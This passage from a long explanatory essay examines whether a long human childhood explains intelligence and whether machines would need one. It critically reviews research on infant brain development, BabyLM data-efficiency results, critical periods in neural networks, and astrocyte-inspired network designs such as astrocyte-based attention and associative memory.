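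The simulation shows that such a runaway process is possible, but not that it happened. Piantadosi and Kidd acknowledge that the results are sensitive to the numbers chosen, and that something else must have brought human ancestors to the starting point. The model could also explain why infants are helpless, but not why a ten-year-old still has years of growing up to do, because it counts a child as mature once the head is almost fully grown. In the equations, a child born after a nine-month pregnancy reaches that point less than 11 months after birth.

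Piantadosi and Kidd also compared 23 groups of closely related primates, excluding humans. They used weaning age as a measure of how helpless the young are, and took intelligence scores from an analysis that combined many laboratory tests. The rank correlation was 0.62, meaning that in about 81% of pairs of groups, the one that weaned later also scored higher on intelligence. The relationship remained after they accounted for how closely the groups were related. Weaning age also predicted intelligence better than brain size did.

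This is good evidence that slow development and intelligence go together in primates, but it does not favour parental care over the other explanations. Weaning age measures how long the young depend on milk, not how helpless they are at birth. Intelligent species would also wean late if their young had a lot to learn, or if their large brains took a long time to grow.

### How immature are human newborns?

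The theory also depends on human babies being born unusually early in their development. The Swiss biologist Adolf Portmann proposed the best-known version of this idea. He thought that human babies spend their first year at a stage that other apes complete in the womb, so human pregnancy would have to last about 21 months to produce a baby as mature as a newborn chimpanzee.

Gómez-Robles and colleagues tested this with data on 140 species of mammals, including 44 primates. At birth, the human brain is slightly under 25% of its adult size, the lowest share of any primate in the sample. But this share can be low because the newborn's brain is small or because the adult's is large. They found that the adult human brain is larger than expected from the pattern in other primates, while the newborn brain is not smaller than expected. Human pregnancy has also become slightly longer since the common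 ancestor with chimpanzees. This fits poorly with the runaway theory's claim that births came earlier as brains grew, unless "earlier" means only at a less mature stage.

The researchers then estimated the stage of brain development that each species has reached at birth, using an existing model that places events, such as the formation of a certain type of neuron, on a scale from 0 to 1. Humans are born at 0.695 and the other great apes at between 0.728 and 0.756. To match them, a human baby would need to stay in the womb until about 321 days after conception instead of 275, a difference of less than seven weeks. Of 215 events in brain development, only 13 moved from before birth to after it, or the reverse, at any point in human evolution, and nearly all of those were the start of myelination in a particular structure.

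These stages are calculated from each species' adult brain size and length of pregnancy rather than observed in newborn brains, but behaviour supports them. Gómez-Robles and colleagues cite a study that tested chimpanzees in their first 30 days on a scale designed for human babies and found that they differed from humans in only one of 25 traits, muscle tone. Human babies look much more helpless partly because they are weak and slow to walk. The large differences between the species appear later, so if slow development made people intelligent, it probably did so mainly after infancy.

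### Does slow development cause intelligence?

It is hard to tell whether a long childhood makes humans smarter, because brain size is correlated with both slow development and intelligence. *Life history impacts on infancy and the evolution of human social cognition* describes a regular relationship across mammals in which larger adult brains take longer to develop. *The degree of altriciality and performance in a cognitive task* reports that species with less developed newborns did better on a test of cognition, but brain volume also predicts scores on that test. Intelligence might therefore come from having a large brain, and slow development might be one of the drawbacks of growing one.

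Both explanations could be true. Childhood may have lengthened because larger brains took longer to build, and children may then have used the extra years to learn, which would have made further delay worthwhile. Liu's finding is the best evidence that evolution also acted on timing, because the synapse genes in the prefrontal cortex were delayed more than the slower growth of the whole brain would explain. This evidence would be more convincing if the chimpanzee synapse counts agreed with it.

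Comparing people with one another largely avoids the problem of brain size, because human brains differ much less in size from one another than from ape brains. If slow development makes brains more intelligent, we might expect more intelligent children to develop more slowly. Philip Shaw and colleagues (2006) seemed to find this when they scanned the brains of about 300 healthy children and young people and grouped them by IQ as average, high or superior.

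*Contribution of Neuroimaging Studies to Understanding Development of Human Cognitive Brain Functions* reports that in the superior group, the frontal cortex was relatively thin at first, thickened quickly until about age 11, and then thinned quickly. In the average group, it was thickest at age seven or eight and changed less. The brightest children's cortex peaked three or four years later, but it changed faster than other children's both before and after the peak, so "slower" is a poor description of its development.

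Later research has not clearly confirmed these curves. *Structural brain correlates of non‐verbal cognitive ability in 5‐year‐old children* cites large recent studies in which the cortex is thickest very early, possibly before the age of two. If those studies are right, Shaw's team did not measure the true peak in any group. Young children also move more in a scanner, which can make the cortex look thinner than it is and create a false peak later.

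Results on cortical thickness and ability also conflict. The same study found that five-year-olds with higher non-verbal ability tended to have a thicker cortex, whereas Shaw's brightest children had started with a thinner one. *Brain volumes and cortical thickness and associations with cognition in children* cites large studies in which more intelligent children have a thinner cortex from the age of ten, close to the age when the cortex of Shaw's brightest children should have been at its thickest. The relationship seems to depend on age and on the part of the brain, and studies have not found a simple rule linking early or late development to ability.

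Late development can also accompany difficulties. In 2007 Shaw's group reported that children with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder reached their greatest cortical thickness about three years later than other children. The group had found roughly the same delay in the brightest children a year earlier.

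## Would a machine need a childhood?

People acquire most of their knowledge and skills after birth, and a machine might have to learn too. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) estimated that programming an imitation of an adult mind might take about sixty people fifty years. He suggested writing a program to imitate a child's mind instead, and then educating it.

### Turing's child machine

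Turing thought an adult mind came from its state at birth, its education and its other experience. He compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism "and lots of blank sheets". If that was right, programmers could hope to write a program that simulated a child's mind and then teach it. They would probably need several attempts, testing how well each version learned before changing the design. Turing compared this to evolution but expected it to be faster, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can choose a change that might fix it.

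He did not think rewards and punishments would be enough. They give a pupil very little information, so the teacher also needs a language for giving instructions. He thought a body mattered less. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from early childhood, showed that education can work if teacher and pupil can communicate with each other. Her case is good evidence that a learner can do without sight and hearing. It is weaker evidence against Fjelland's view that computers would have to grow up in a culture, because Keller had a sense of touch and a family.

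Language models partly follow Turing's plan. Engineers write a learning procedure with little knowledge built in, and training supplies the rest. Turing assumed that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a child, but today's models train on far more words than any child could hear.

### Childhood as a time to explore

The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik thinks childhood helps solve a problem that any learner faces. A learner that always uses the best method it knows gets good results now, but may never find a better one. Children can explore because adults feed and protect them. Gopnik (2019), in *A Separate Kind of Intelligence*, notes that by the age of seven, chimpanzees produce as much food as they eat, while children in foraging societies don't until about fifteen.

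She compares childhood to simulated annealing, a method computers use to search for good solutions. The program starts with any solution and makes a random change. It keeps every change that improves the result. If a change makes the result worse by an amount d, the program keeps it with this probability:

exp(−d / T)

The temperature, T, starts high and gradually falls. When d is 1, the program keeps 61% of bad changes at a temperature of 2, but only 0.7% at 0.2. Accepting bad changes early lets the search escape a mediocre solution that any small change would make worse. Gopnik thinks children's noisy, impulsive behaviour does something similar, while adults are better at planning and concentrating on what already works.

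Gopnik suggests that AI systems should play, seek out evidence that could prove them wrong, and learn from earlier generations while still trying new things. A machine could do all this without taking fifteen years. A child needs protection because a bad experiment can be fatal, but a program can fail millions of times in a simulation. Researchers told her that they already use annealing schedules all the time but choose them more by craft than by theory.

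In the discussion after Gopnik's talk, Neil Gershenfeld objected that simulated annealing makes poor use of information about which small changes would help. Training by backpropagation depends on that information. He described newer methods that sample widely at first and later make more use of that information. Gopnik's comparison therefore supports letting a machine explore before it settles on an approach, but engineers can't use it to decide which method to use.

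### Could a machine grow up in a day?

A writer on the forum LessWrong known as bhauth used childhood to argue that machines could improve themselves very quickly. The argument in *AI self-improvement is possible* (2023) runs roughly as follows:

1. A long childhood is a large evolutionary disadvantage, so it must bring some benefit. Horses grow bigger than people and finish growing sooner, so the extra time must be for the brain rather than the body.
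2. People might be more intelligent than other animals because they start with a better brain design and learn by trial and error as other animals do. But a better design should show its advantage early. Gifted adults were, on average, more capable as children, and artificial networks that end up performing better also tend to do better early in training.
3. Human children are slower than most young animals to learn basic actions such as walking, so a better starting design is probably not the explanation.
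4. A network with more layers might learn more slowly, but it would also react more slowly. Human reaction times are similar to those of other animals of the same size.
5. The remaining possibility is that children use their early abilities to build better ones, improving their own minds from a level below that of an adult human.
6. Electrical signals travel about a million times as fast in wires as in neurons, and a transistor can switch more than ten million times as fast as a synapse passes on a signal. A machine could therefore go through the same process in between five minutes and one day, or longer if many of the steps had to happen one after another.

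The post gives no calculation for those times. A machine would have to run at about 7,300 times real time to fit a 20-year childhood into a day, and at about 2.1 million times real time to fit it into five minutes.

The first step leaves out other possible reasons for slow growth, including the energy a child's brain uses and the slow pace at which human neurons mature. bhauth also says that humans take longer to reach adulthood than any other animal, but Greenland sharks take about 150 years, and researchers don't attribute this to intelligence.

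The claim about gifted adults is probably true, although bhauth gave no source for it and a commenter asked for one. Ian Deary and colleagues retested people at age 77 who had taken an intelligence test in Scotland at 11, and found a correlation of 0.63 between the two sets of scores. bhauth replied to the commenter that the point was only that smarter people do not develop more slowly as children. Shaw's brain scans suggested that they do develop more slowly in one respect, but later research has not clearly confirmed this.

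Even if the claim is true, it doesn't support the third step. Those Scottish children all grew up on the human timetable, so comparing them cannot show what happens when evolution changes it. Artificial networks don't always follow the pattern. Engineers often adjust the weights in large steps at first, which can make results worse early in training but better at the end.

Another commenter dismissed the whole argument, saying slow development is "just biology". The commenter wrote that a baby with a more mature brain would need another three months in the womb, and its head would endanger the mother. That explains little of human childhood, most of which comes long after birth. Slow-maturing cells and limited energy are better examples of constraints that computers don't share. But learning would still be necessary without these constraints, since a child whose neurons matured overnight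 would still have to learn a language.

In a follow-up post, *human intelligence may be alignment-limited* (2023), bhauth considered whether evolution limited human self-improvement. People's goals change as their minds develop, and too much self-improvement might turn them away from survival and reproduction. If the same thing happened in machines, their intelligence might stop at about human level. A commenter objected that a machine with a different design and constraints need not have the same limit. bhauth treated the limit as one possibility and offered no experiment to test it.

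### Are infants learning a foundation model?

The fifth step of bhauth's argument works only if there are no other explanations for slow development. *Helpless infants are learning a foundation model* (Cusack, Ranzato and Charvet, 2024) offers one. A foundation model is a large network that learns general patterns from a lot of data and can then learn many specific tasks quickly. It usually learns these patterns by self-supervised learning, in which the data provide the answers. A language model, for example, learns by predicting the next word in a passage and comparing the prediction with the actual word.

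Babies can perceive the world long before they can do much in it. Brain scans show responses to touch in newborns, and different responses to faces, places and bodies at some point between two and nine months. Cusack and colleagues think babies spend this time finding patterns in what they see and hear, and only later connect those patterns to words and actions. They cite research on simulated agents, in which an agent that learns one movement by trial and error has to start again to learn another, while one that has first watched without acting adapts more easily.

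This would explain why a capable learner might look slow at first. But it is still a hypothesis, and the paper notes that macaques pose a difficulty for it, because they are helpless for less time than human babies yet seem to represent what they see in much the same way. The theory also doesn't explain why learning from observation would require helplessness, since a foal can look around while it walks. It is about infancy, so it does little to explain why children need so many more years to grow up. If the theory is right, AI developers already copy this part of childhood when they train a model to predict text before teaching it particular tasks.

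### Time and experience

Childhood gives a person time and a lot of experience, which comes in a particular order. A machine might need the experience without needing the years. Computers can process many passages of text at once, and a thousand robots can together collect almost three years of experience in a day. But some lessons still take time. Learning how patients respond to a year of treatment takes a year, unless someone has already recorded the results or can simulate them accurately. This delay is a better objection to bhauth's estimate than the speed of neurons, because faster electronics don't make the outside world respond any faster.

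The amount of experience is easiest to compare for language. Cusack and colleagues assume that a baby hears a million words a month. At that rate, a child would hear this many by the age of 13:

1 million × 12 × 13 = 156 million words

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, says that its Pro model trained on 33 trillion tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model processes. *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026) counted 1.95 tokens per word in a collection of simple English text. Using that figure gives:

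33 trillion ÷ 1.95 ≈ 17 trillion words

The model therefore processed about 108,000 times as many words as a 13-year-old has heard. A child hearing a million words a month would need 1.4 million years to hear that many.

Both totals are rough. Children hear very different amounts of speech, and training data often include computer code, which doesn't divide neatly into words. Token counts also depend on how a model splits up text. *Motif 3* (2026) reports training on 12.5 trillion tokens, counted by its own method, but several other methods would count more than 15 trillion. These uncertainties are far too small to explain a 100,000-fold difference.

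A larger problem is that the comparison counts only words. Children also see, touch and move things, and learn what happens when they drop a cup. Cusack and colleagues assume that a baby sees a new object every ten seconds for ten hours a day, or about 1.3 million in the first year. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, about 50 times as much data as the largest language models were trained on at the time.

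Much of what a child sees is repetitive, though, and blind children also become fluent speakers. Sight therefore can't be the main reason children need so few words to learn a language. Touch and action are harder to rule out, because blind children have plenty of both.

Evolution also gives the child a head start. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each carrying two bits, so it can hold at most about 750 megabytes. DeepSeek's Pro model has 1.6 trillion adjustable numbers. Genes cannot specify that many connections one by one, but they can set up useful wiring and efficient ways of learning. Engineers may find equally efficient methods for machines, but the gap in data shows that their present methods are much less efficient than a child's.

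### Training on a child's share of words

The BabyLM Challenge tests how much a language model can learn from about as many words as a child hears. Since 2023, researchers have competed to train the best models on at most 100 million words of text, or 10 million in a smaller contest. Models can process the same text more than once. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) explains that processing a thousand-word article ten times counts as ten thousand words of exposure. The current rules allow up to a billion words of exposure in the larger contest, several times as many as a 13-year-old has heard.

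The main grammar test gives a model pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, and measures how often the model assigns a higher probability to the correct one. Guessing would score 50%, and individual people score nearly 90%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reviews the results so far and reports that the best model trained on 10 million words scored 81%, and the best trained on 100 million scored 86%.

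Models do much worse on some harder points of grammar. To turn "The boy who is sleeping can swim" into a question, English speakers move "can" to the front, although "is" comes first. Models of a standard design did little better than chance at forming questions, even after training on 50 million words. Bazin and colleagues cite studies suggesting that by the age of five, after hearing roughly that many words, children process grammar much as adults do.

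Unlike these small models, large models can also learn a new task from a few examples in a prompt, without any change to their weights. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the BabyLM models had too little data to develop this ability reliably. It cites research suggesting that the necessary circuits appear only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. At 1.95 tokens per word, that is 8 to 16 times as many words as a 13-year-old has heard.

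If language models need so much text because they lack sight or a teacher, providing these should help, but so far it hasn't helped much in BabyLM. In 2025 one contest let models learn from pictures as well as text, but its only entry did worse than the organisers' own models. Another contest let a small model learn from a larger one's reactions to its writing. Charpentier and colleagues found that scores there were generally lower than in the main text-only contest. These are weak tests of what a child gains from living among people and things, because a captioned photograph is very different from a cup the child can pick up. NeurIPS's *The BabyVLM Workshop* (2026) announced a new competition on learning language with the help of vision and other senses.

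BabyLM has produced some gains. A few models trained on 100 million words or fewer came close to Llama 70B, a far larger model, on the grammar test, though they fell short of it on a broader set of language tasks. But in 2025 no entry in the 100-million-word contest beat the previous year's winning design. Contestants also use small models and modest computing power, so their scores are not an upper limit on what a model could learn from this much text. Wilcox et al. (2025) concluded from the 2023 contest that models can learn robust rules of language from a human-sized amount of text, though not yet by methods that resemble a child's.

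### Does the order matter?

Children hear simple sentences before complicated ones, and many BabyLM teams have tried giving their models text in a similar order, sorted by sentence length, variety of words or grammatical complexity. According to Bazin and colleagues, none of these methods consistently improved the results. Reordering the text according to how the model responded to it made more difference. Training on speech addressed to children did not consistently help either. In one comparison, models trained on 4.3 million words from conversations with children scored the same on the grammar test as models trained on Wikipedia.

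Some image-recognition networks benefit from training in stages. Newborn babies see poorly, and *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning* simulates this by training networks briefly on blurred images before showing them sharp ones. These networks became better at learning broad categories and kept this advantage when they went on to learn finer distinctions.

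In animals, a critical period is a stage of development when missing some kind of experience causes a lasting deficit. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2019) found something similar in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*. They trained a network to classify small photographs, first using blurred images and then sharp ones. The network recovered almost fully if they removed the blur early. But if the blur lasted for 140 passes through the images, the network still misclassified more than 18% of images after long training on sharp ones, compared with about 6% for a network trained only on sharp images. Turning the images upside down for a while had no lasting effect.

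Language models seem to have no critical period for learning a second language. In *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (2024), Constantinescu and colleagues found that delaying a model's exposure to a second language did not make that language harder to learn, although a delay does make it harder for people. The model also forgot its first language when training on it stopped, whereas people who stop hearing theirs after early childhood mostly keep it. The researchers could produce the human pattern by making the model's weights harder to change partway through training. A critical period is therefore not an inevitable result of learning from data, but engineers can add one if it proves useful.

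Developers of larger models already train them in stages. *Think Twice* (2026) describes a model trained first on broad text and code, which made up 69% of its data. The next 26% had more mathematics, science and software engineering, and the last 5% was selected proofs, competition problems and reference documents. The order resembles schooling, but the developers chose it and could go through it as fast as their computers allowed.

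### Copying what a model has learned

A child who learns to read cannot pass the skill directly to another brain. Learning to read changes the strength of a vast number of synapses, and nobody can measure them all in a living person. Even a complete set of measurements would be of little use, because no two people's brains have the same connections. Each child therefore has to learn to read from the start, with help from teachers and books.

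A trained model is a list of numbers with instructions for using them. DeepSeek has published the files for its V4 models, so anyone with suitable computers can download a copy that does what the original does. Developers can also combine what separate models have learned. *DeepSeek-V4* describes training specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding, then training a single model to imitate them all. It is as if several people studied different subjects at the same time and one of them ended up with all their knowledge.

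Data efficiency matters less to the cost of AGI because a model can be trained once and then copied. If a million copies of DeepSeek's model were at work, its 17 trillion words of training would come to 17 million words per copy, about as many as a child hears in 17 months. A million children would hear 156 trillion words in total by the age of 13. A machine that learns very inefficiently can therefore need less training data per worker than people do, as long as the copies need the same knowledge.

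Copying a trained machine helps less when a job depends on something that was not in the training data, such as the habits of a particular workplace or the results of a new experiment. There may be only a few examples to learn from, and a person might learn from them much faster than the machine would. Identical copies also start with the same blind spots, whereas a million children grow up with different experiences and try different things.

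## Do artificial networks work better with glia-like parts?

Engineers can test whether astrocytes do something that ordinary artificial networks cannot. If they do, a network with a built-in model of astrocytes should have abilities that a similar network without one lacks. Researchers have built several such networks since 2023. Much of this work starts from the transformer, the design behind today's large language models.

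### How attention works

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, and an operation called attention passes information between tokens. The network computes three more lists from each token: a query for searching the other tokens, a key for their queries to match, and a value containing the information to pass on. To update token t, it multiplies the query qₜ by the key kᵢ of each token i, number by number, and adds up the products. This gives a matching score, kᵢ·qₜ. The network then takes a weighted average of the values:

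attention(t) = Σᵢ αᵢvᵢ, where αᵢ = exp(kᵢ·qₜ) / Σⱼ exp(kⱼ·qₜ)

Suppose the network is processing "it" in a sentence about a tired cat, and the scores for "cat", "sat" and "the" are 3, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 20.1, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 23.8. Dividing each by this total gives weights of about 84%, 11% and 4%, so the new description of "it" comes mostly from "cat".

It is hard to see how neurons could do this. All the earlier words must be available at once, and the division needs a total over all of them, but a synapse has direct access only to the two neurons it joins.

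### An astrocyte that does the division

In *Building transformers from neurons and astrocytes*, Kozachkov, Kastanenka and Krotov (2023) designed a network in which neurons and an astrocyte carry out attention together. The network alternates between writing and reading.

In the writing phase, tokens arrive one at a time. Synapses between neurons that are active together grow stronger, which stores each value with its key. The connections from the neurons to the astrocyte also change to keep a running total of the neurons' responses to the keys.

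During reading, the network receives a query. The synapses add up the stored values, each multiplied by the exponential of its score, while calcium in the astrocyte rises in proportion to the sum of those exponentials. The calcium evens out across the astrocyte's branches, and the astrocyte divides the strength of every synapse it wraps by the resulting level. In the example above, the astrocyte contributes only the number 23.8, apart from a constant that cancels out.

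The match with a transformer is approximate and improves as the network gets more neurons. To check it, the team copied weights from the first block of ALBERT, a small language model, into the network and ran 200 words through it. With 100,000 hidden neurons, the astrocyte's calcium closely followed the totals that ALBERT divides by. A similar check with an image-recognition transformer also worked. Because the network was built to copy a transformer, these checks confirm the mathematics but do not show any advantage over a transformer.

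Kozachkov and colleagues also described a version without astrocytes, in which an inhibitory neuron computes the total and does the division if its signals reach the right part of the receiving cell's dendrites. Neuroscientists dispute whether this kind of inhibition can divide. The team prefers the astrocyte partly because its slow signals could hold the words of a sentence in memory.

But slowness is also a problem for the theory. People often hear two or three words a second, so the connections from neurons to astrocytes would have to change within a fraction of a second. Nobody has yet observed such fast changes, although the paper suggests that recording methods may be too poor to detect them.

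The paper also describes an experiment that could count against the theory. Researchers would train a transformer and an animal on the same memory task, such as tracking position while moving, and compare the transformer's activity with that of the animal's hippocampus. If the two remained just as similar after the researchers silenced the hippocampal astrocytes, those cells were probably not performing the transformer-like computation. Researchers don't yet have a good way to switch these cells off selectively and then on again.

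### Memories stored between synapses

In *Neuron–astrocyte associative memory* (Kozachkov, Slotine and Krotov, 2025), the astrocyte also stores memories. An associative memory recalls a whole pattern from a damaged or partial version of it. The classic design is the Hopfield network, in which a weight connects each pair of neurons. Each stored pattern is like the bottom of a valley, and a network that starts from a damaged pattern moves downhill to the nearest one. With too many patterns, the valleys merge and recall fails. *Modern Hopfield Networks for graph embedding* gives the limit as 0.138 patterns per neuron, or 138 patterns for a network of 1,000 neurons.

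A network can store far more if each interaction involves more than two neurons, but a synapse joins only two. In the 2025 model, calcium flows between branches of the astrocyte. A flow between two branches links the two synapses they wrap, and so links four neurons. Let Tᵢⱼₖₗ be the strength of the flow between the branch at the synapse joining neurons i and j and the branch at the synapse joining k and l. If ξᵢ is the state of neuron i in a pattern, the network stores its patterns by setting:

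Tᵢⱼₖₗ = Σ ξᵢξⱼξₖξₗ, summed over all the patterns

The memories are therefore stored in the calcium flows. The number of patterns the network can store grows as N³, where N is the number of neurons, so doubling the neurons allows eight times as many patterns. The model has roughly N² parts, mostly synapses and astrocyte branches, so the number of patterns per part grows in proportion to N. In an earlier design that used only neurons, the number of patterns per part stayed constant.

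This advantage depends on counting the branches but not the connections between them. To store N³ patterns, the model needs a separate adjustable connection between every pair of branches, or about N⁴ connections. Each pattern contains N bits, so N³ patterns contain N⁴ bits, or about one bit per connection. A Hopfield network stores roughly N patterns of N bits in N² connections, which is also about one bit per connection. The astrocyte model holds more because it has many more connections. If its branches did not communicate, its capacity would grow only in proportion to N.

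Nobody knows how many separately adjustable connections a real astrocyte has. MIT News' *Overlooked cells might explain the human brain’s huge storage capacity* therefore overstates the result when it reports that the model stores "more than enough to account for the brain’s memory capacity".

In one simulation, the network stored 25 small photographs and recalled the four that the team tested. In another, the team trained the network with backpropagation, and it filled in photographs that had roughly 40% of their pixels hidden. The design works, but 25 photographs are too few to test how capacity grows.

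The theory predicts that blocking the spread of calcium inside astrocytes would significantly impair recall. A clean test would have to stop calcium moving between an astrocyte's branches while leaving the rest of the cell working. The mice without the IP3R2 channel don't provide that test, because their astrocytes still had plenty of calcium activity in the fine branches.

A programmer can link four neurons without an astrocyte, because a computer can multiply four numbers directly. *Modern Hopfield Networks for graph embedding* describes software memories whose capacity grows exponentially with size, which is faster than N³, and notes that attention is a special case of this kind of memory. Kozachkov and colleagues found that their own model approximates attention when every T equals 1.

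### Tests with a few hundred units

Most experiments with astrocyte-like parts have used networks that are tiny compared with leading AI models. Companies rarely publish the size of their best models, but DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, has 1.6 trillion adjustable numbers.

Vivet and Arenas (2026), in *Emergent Self-Attention from Astrocyte-Gated Associative Memory Dynamics*, simulated a memory with 20 to 30 neurons. Each stored pattern has a gain, which represents the astrocytes' effect on the synapses that support it. The gains always add up to 1, so one can grow only if others shrink. Patterns that resemble the network's current state gain influence until the gains settle at:

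pᵢ = exp(fᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ/T)

Here fᵢ measures how closely pattern i resembles the current state, and T controls how evenly the gains are spread. The gains have the same form as attention weights, but in this network they result from competition between patterns.

Vivet and Arenas stored between 2 and 200 patterns in 20 neurons. Their network made fewer errors on average than a Hopfield network or the 2025 astrocyte model, especially with many patterns. But a Hopfield network with 20 neurons can hold only about three patterns, so it was bound to fail with 200. The comparison left out the newer software memories, which would have been a harder test.

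The network also tended to settle on the wrong memory when its neurons were much faster than its gains, because the neurons reached an answer before the gains could help. Real neurons are much faster than astrocytes. Vivet and Arenas acknowledge that biologists still dispute how much astrocyte calcium affects synapses under normal conditions, and they treat the gains as a summary of several possible mechanisms.

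*Characterizing Learning in Spiking Neural Networks with Astrocyte-Like Units* tested whether slow, astrocyte-like units help a network of spiking neurons learn. When a spike arrives, a neuron-like unit's activity jumps and then fades, while an astrocyte-like unit's activity builds up over several time steps. The network received 50 steps of a chaotic system and had to predict the next 50. The largest version had 400 neuron-like and 1,300 astrocyte-like units.

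Learning was fastest at around two astrocyte-like units per neuron-like unit. The researchers call the effects modest, and when they analysed the number of each kind of unit together with the total, only the total made a clear difference, with larger networks learning faster. Every network had at least one astrocyte-like unit per neuron-like unit, so there was no neuron-only network to show whether the slow astrocyte-like units helped at all.

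The paper says the 2:1 ratio is close to some estimates for the brain, but those estimates include all glia. Vasile and colleagues cite counts of only about 0.3 astrocytes per neuron in the human cortex.

### Reading longer texts

Standard attention compares every token with every other, so a text twice as long needs four times as many comparisons. In *RMAAT*, Mia, Bal and Sengupta (2026) tried to reduce this computation with ideas from astrocytes. Their model processes a text in segments and carries a small set of memory tokens from one segment to the next. After each segment, it scales down the memory according to a curve from a simulation of astrocytes, in which a slow process approaches its limit. Within each segment, it uses a form of attention that needs less computation and is based partly on the 2023 astrocyte network.

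Mia and colleagues tested the model on the Long Range Arena, a set of five tasks with long inputs. They compared it with other models, including a standard transformer and a recurrent memory transformer, which also carries memory between segments but has no astrocyte-inspired parts.

| Model | Document retrieval | Average of five tasks | Peak memory, document retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 57.5% | 54.4% | 5.2 GB |
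| Recurrent memory transformer | 79.3% | 63.6% | 18.3 GB |
| RMAAT | 83.2% | 68.0% | 3.4 GB |

They then removed parts of the model to see which ones mattered, and found that the astrocyte-inspired parts improved accuracy by a few percentage points. Without the astrocyte curve, accuracy on document retrieval fell from 83.2% to 80.5%. Replacing the astrocyte-inspired attention with a plainer version lowered it to 79.2%. Most of the memory saving came from the training method, which stores only the memory tokens and recalculates everything else when needed. With ordinary training, the model needed 15 GB and was about as accurate. Engineers already use recalculation to save memory in networks with no astrocyte-inspired parts.

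The comparison also left out state-space models, a family of networks designed for long inputs. One of these, S4, has no glia-like parts, but Albert Gu and colleagues reported in 2021 that it scored more than 85% on the benchmark's image task. RMAAT scored 64.8% on that task several years later.

RMAAT is also small. Training it used at most 5.3 GB of memory, while DeepSeek's model would take up 1,600 GB even at one byte per adjustable number. Mia and colleagues leave larger models to future work.

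### Learning from a few noisy pictures

*The Neuromorphic Supremacy* makes the strongest claim for astrocyte-like parts. Its title refers to quantum supremacy, when a quantum computer does something that ordinary computers cannot do in practice. The researchers passed pictures through a simulated network of spiking neurons and astrocytes before giving them to a standard image classifier, either a convolutional network or a transformer.

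The gains look large. One test used ten classes of handwritten characters, with 15 training examples per class. The convolutional network scored below 30% alone and 90% with the astrocyte network in front of it. With five examples per class, the combination still scored 73%. On handwritten digits, with a single example of each, a transformer improved from about 21% to 35%.

But the test pictures had random specks added. A classifier could fail because it had learned too little from a few examples or because the specks confused it. When the researchers trained on 750 clean examples of each digit and tested on clean pictures, every network scored above 96%. As they added specks, the plain convolutional network's accuracy fell to the level of guessing. Putting an ordinary image filter in front of it worked about as well as the astrocyte network until the specks became very dense.

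The transformer with the astrocyte network in front of it did better than the convolutional network with a filter, but the researchers did not try a filter with the transformer or use filters in the tests with few examples. Much of the improvement may therefore come from cleaning the pictures, which is useful but doesn't require a new kind of computation.

### Training, adapting and repairing

*Astrocyte Biocomputing* covers two methods based on astrocytes. One trains a network without backpropagation, the standard method of sending errors backwards through the network. Instead, the computer slightly changes the network's weights, which are its adjustable numbers, and checks whether the error rises or falls. Random changes make this slow, so an astrocyte-like network suggests better ones. An image-recognition network with 550,000 weights trained this way came close to the accuracy of standard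 training. In that test, however, the researchers used backpropagation to calculate the suggestions the astrocytes were supposed to supply. DeepSeek's model is about three million times as large as the network tested.

The other method gives a network slow rhythms, which make different groups of units work together as the input changes. The researchers used it to detect faults in data from jet engines and two water systems. They measured success with the F1 score, which is 1 if a detector catches every fault with no false alarms.

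| Data | Best earlier result | Without rhythms | With rhythms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jet engines | 0.956 | 0.676 | 0.831 |
| Water treatment | 0.811 | 0.792 | 0.871 |
| Water distribution | 0.377 | 0.318 | 0.694 |

The rhythms improved the detectors on all three datasets. With them, the detectors beat the best earlier results on two, but on the third, the jet engines, an existing method without the rhythms still did best. These are some of the better results for astrocyte-inspired methods, but they concern a narrow task. The paper nevertheless concludes that AI based only on neurons leaves out a "necessary and powerful computational layer". One of its authors founded a company called Astrocomputing.AI, and some may be named on a pending patent application.

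*A neural-astrocyte architecture implements a hybrid automaton for evidence accumulation* (Vedovati, Monosov and colleagues, 2026) describes a model in which a slow network represents astrocytes and a fast one represents neurons. The fast network had to apply one of four rules, and the correct rule changed without warning. The slow network's only input was whether each attempt earned a reward, and it used this to choose the rule for the next one. When the right choice earned a reward 90% of the time, the slow network usually switched rules after a single failure. When rewards were less reliable, it switched only after more failures.

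This resembles the way the zebrafish stop swimming after repeated failures. Both parts of the model, though, are ordinary recurrent networks trained with standard methods. Vedovati and colleagues compare the design to hypernetworks, an existing software technique in which one network sets the weights of another.

Astrocytes may also be a useful model for repairing hardware. *STAR* (2026) simulates a small network in which some synapses are stuck on or off. A simulated astrocyte strengthens the healthy synapses when others are stuck off, and weakens them when others are stuck on. This brings the network's average activity back towards normal, though a network with normal average activity can still give wrong answers.

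### What would show that glia are necessary?

If astrocytes carry out attention in the brain, they are far more important to thought than biologists once assumed. But most large language models already carry out attention without astrocytes. Confirming the theory would therefore weaken the argument that machines lack something essential, because it would show that astrocytes do something ordinary software already does. The same applies to switching between rules, if hypernetworks can do what Vedovati's astrocytes do.

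To show that general intelligence needs glia-like parts, researchers would have to start with an ability it requires, such as learning an unfamiliar job from a few examples. Standard networks would have to keep failing at it even with more data, more computing power and the best training methods available. Adding a glia-like part would then have to solve the problem, and other laboratories would have to get the same result. If standard networks caught up as they grew, this would support only the claim that glia-like parts reduce the resources needed. The experiments so far fall far short of this standard because they used small networks and often left out the strongest competing methods.

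Even a clear success would show only that machines need something that works like an astrocyte. All these models run on ordinary computers, so engineers could add that part as software. To show that a machine needs living glia, someone would have to find something useful that real astrocytes do and an accurate simulation cannot.

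## How much more computing power would glia and complex neurons demand?

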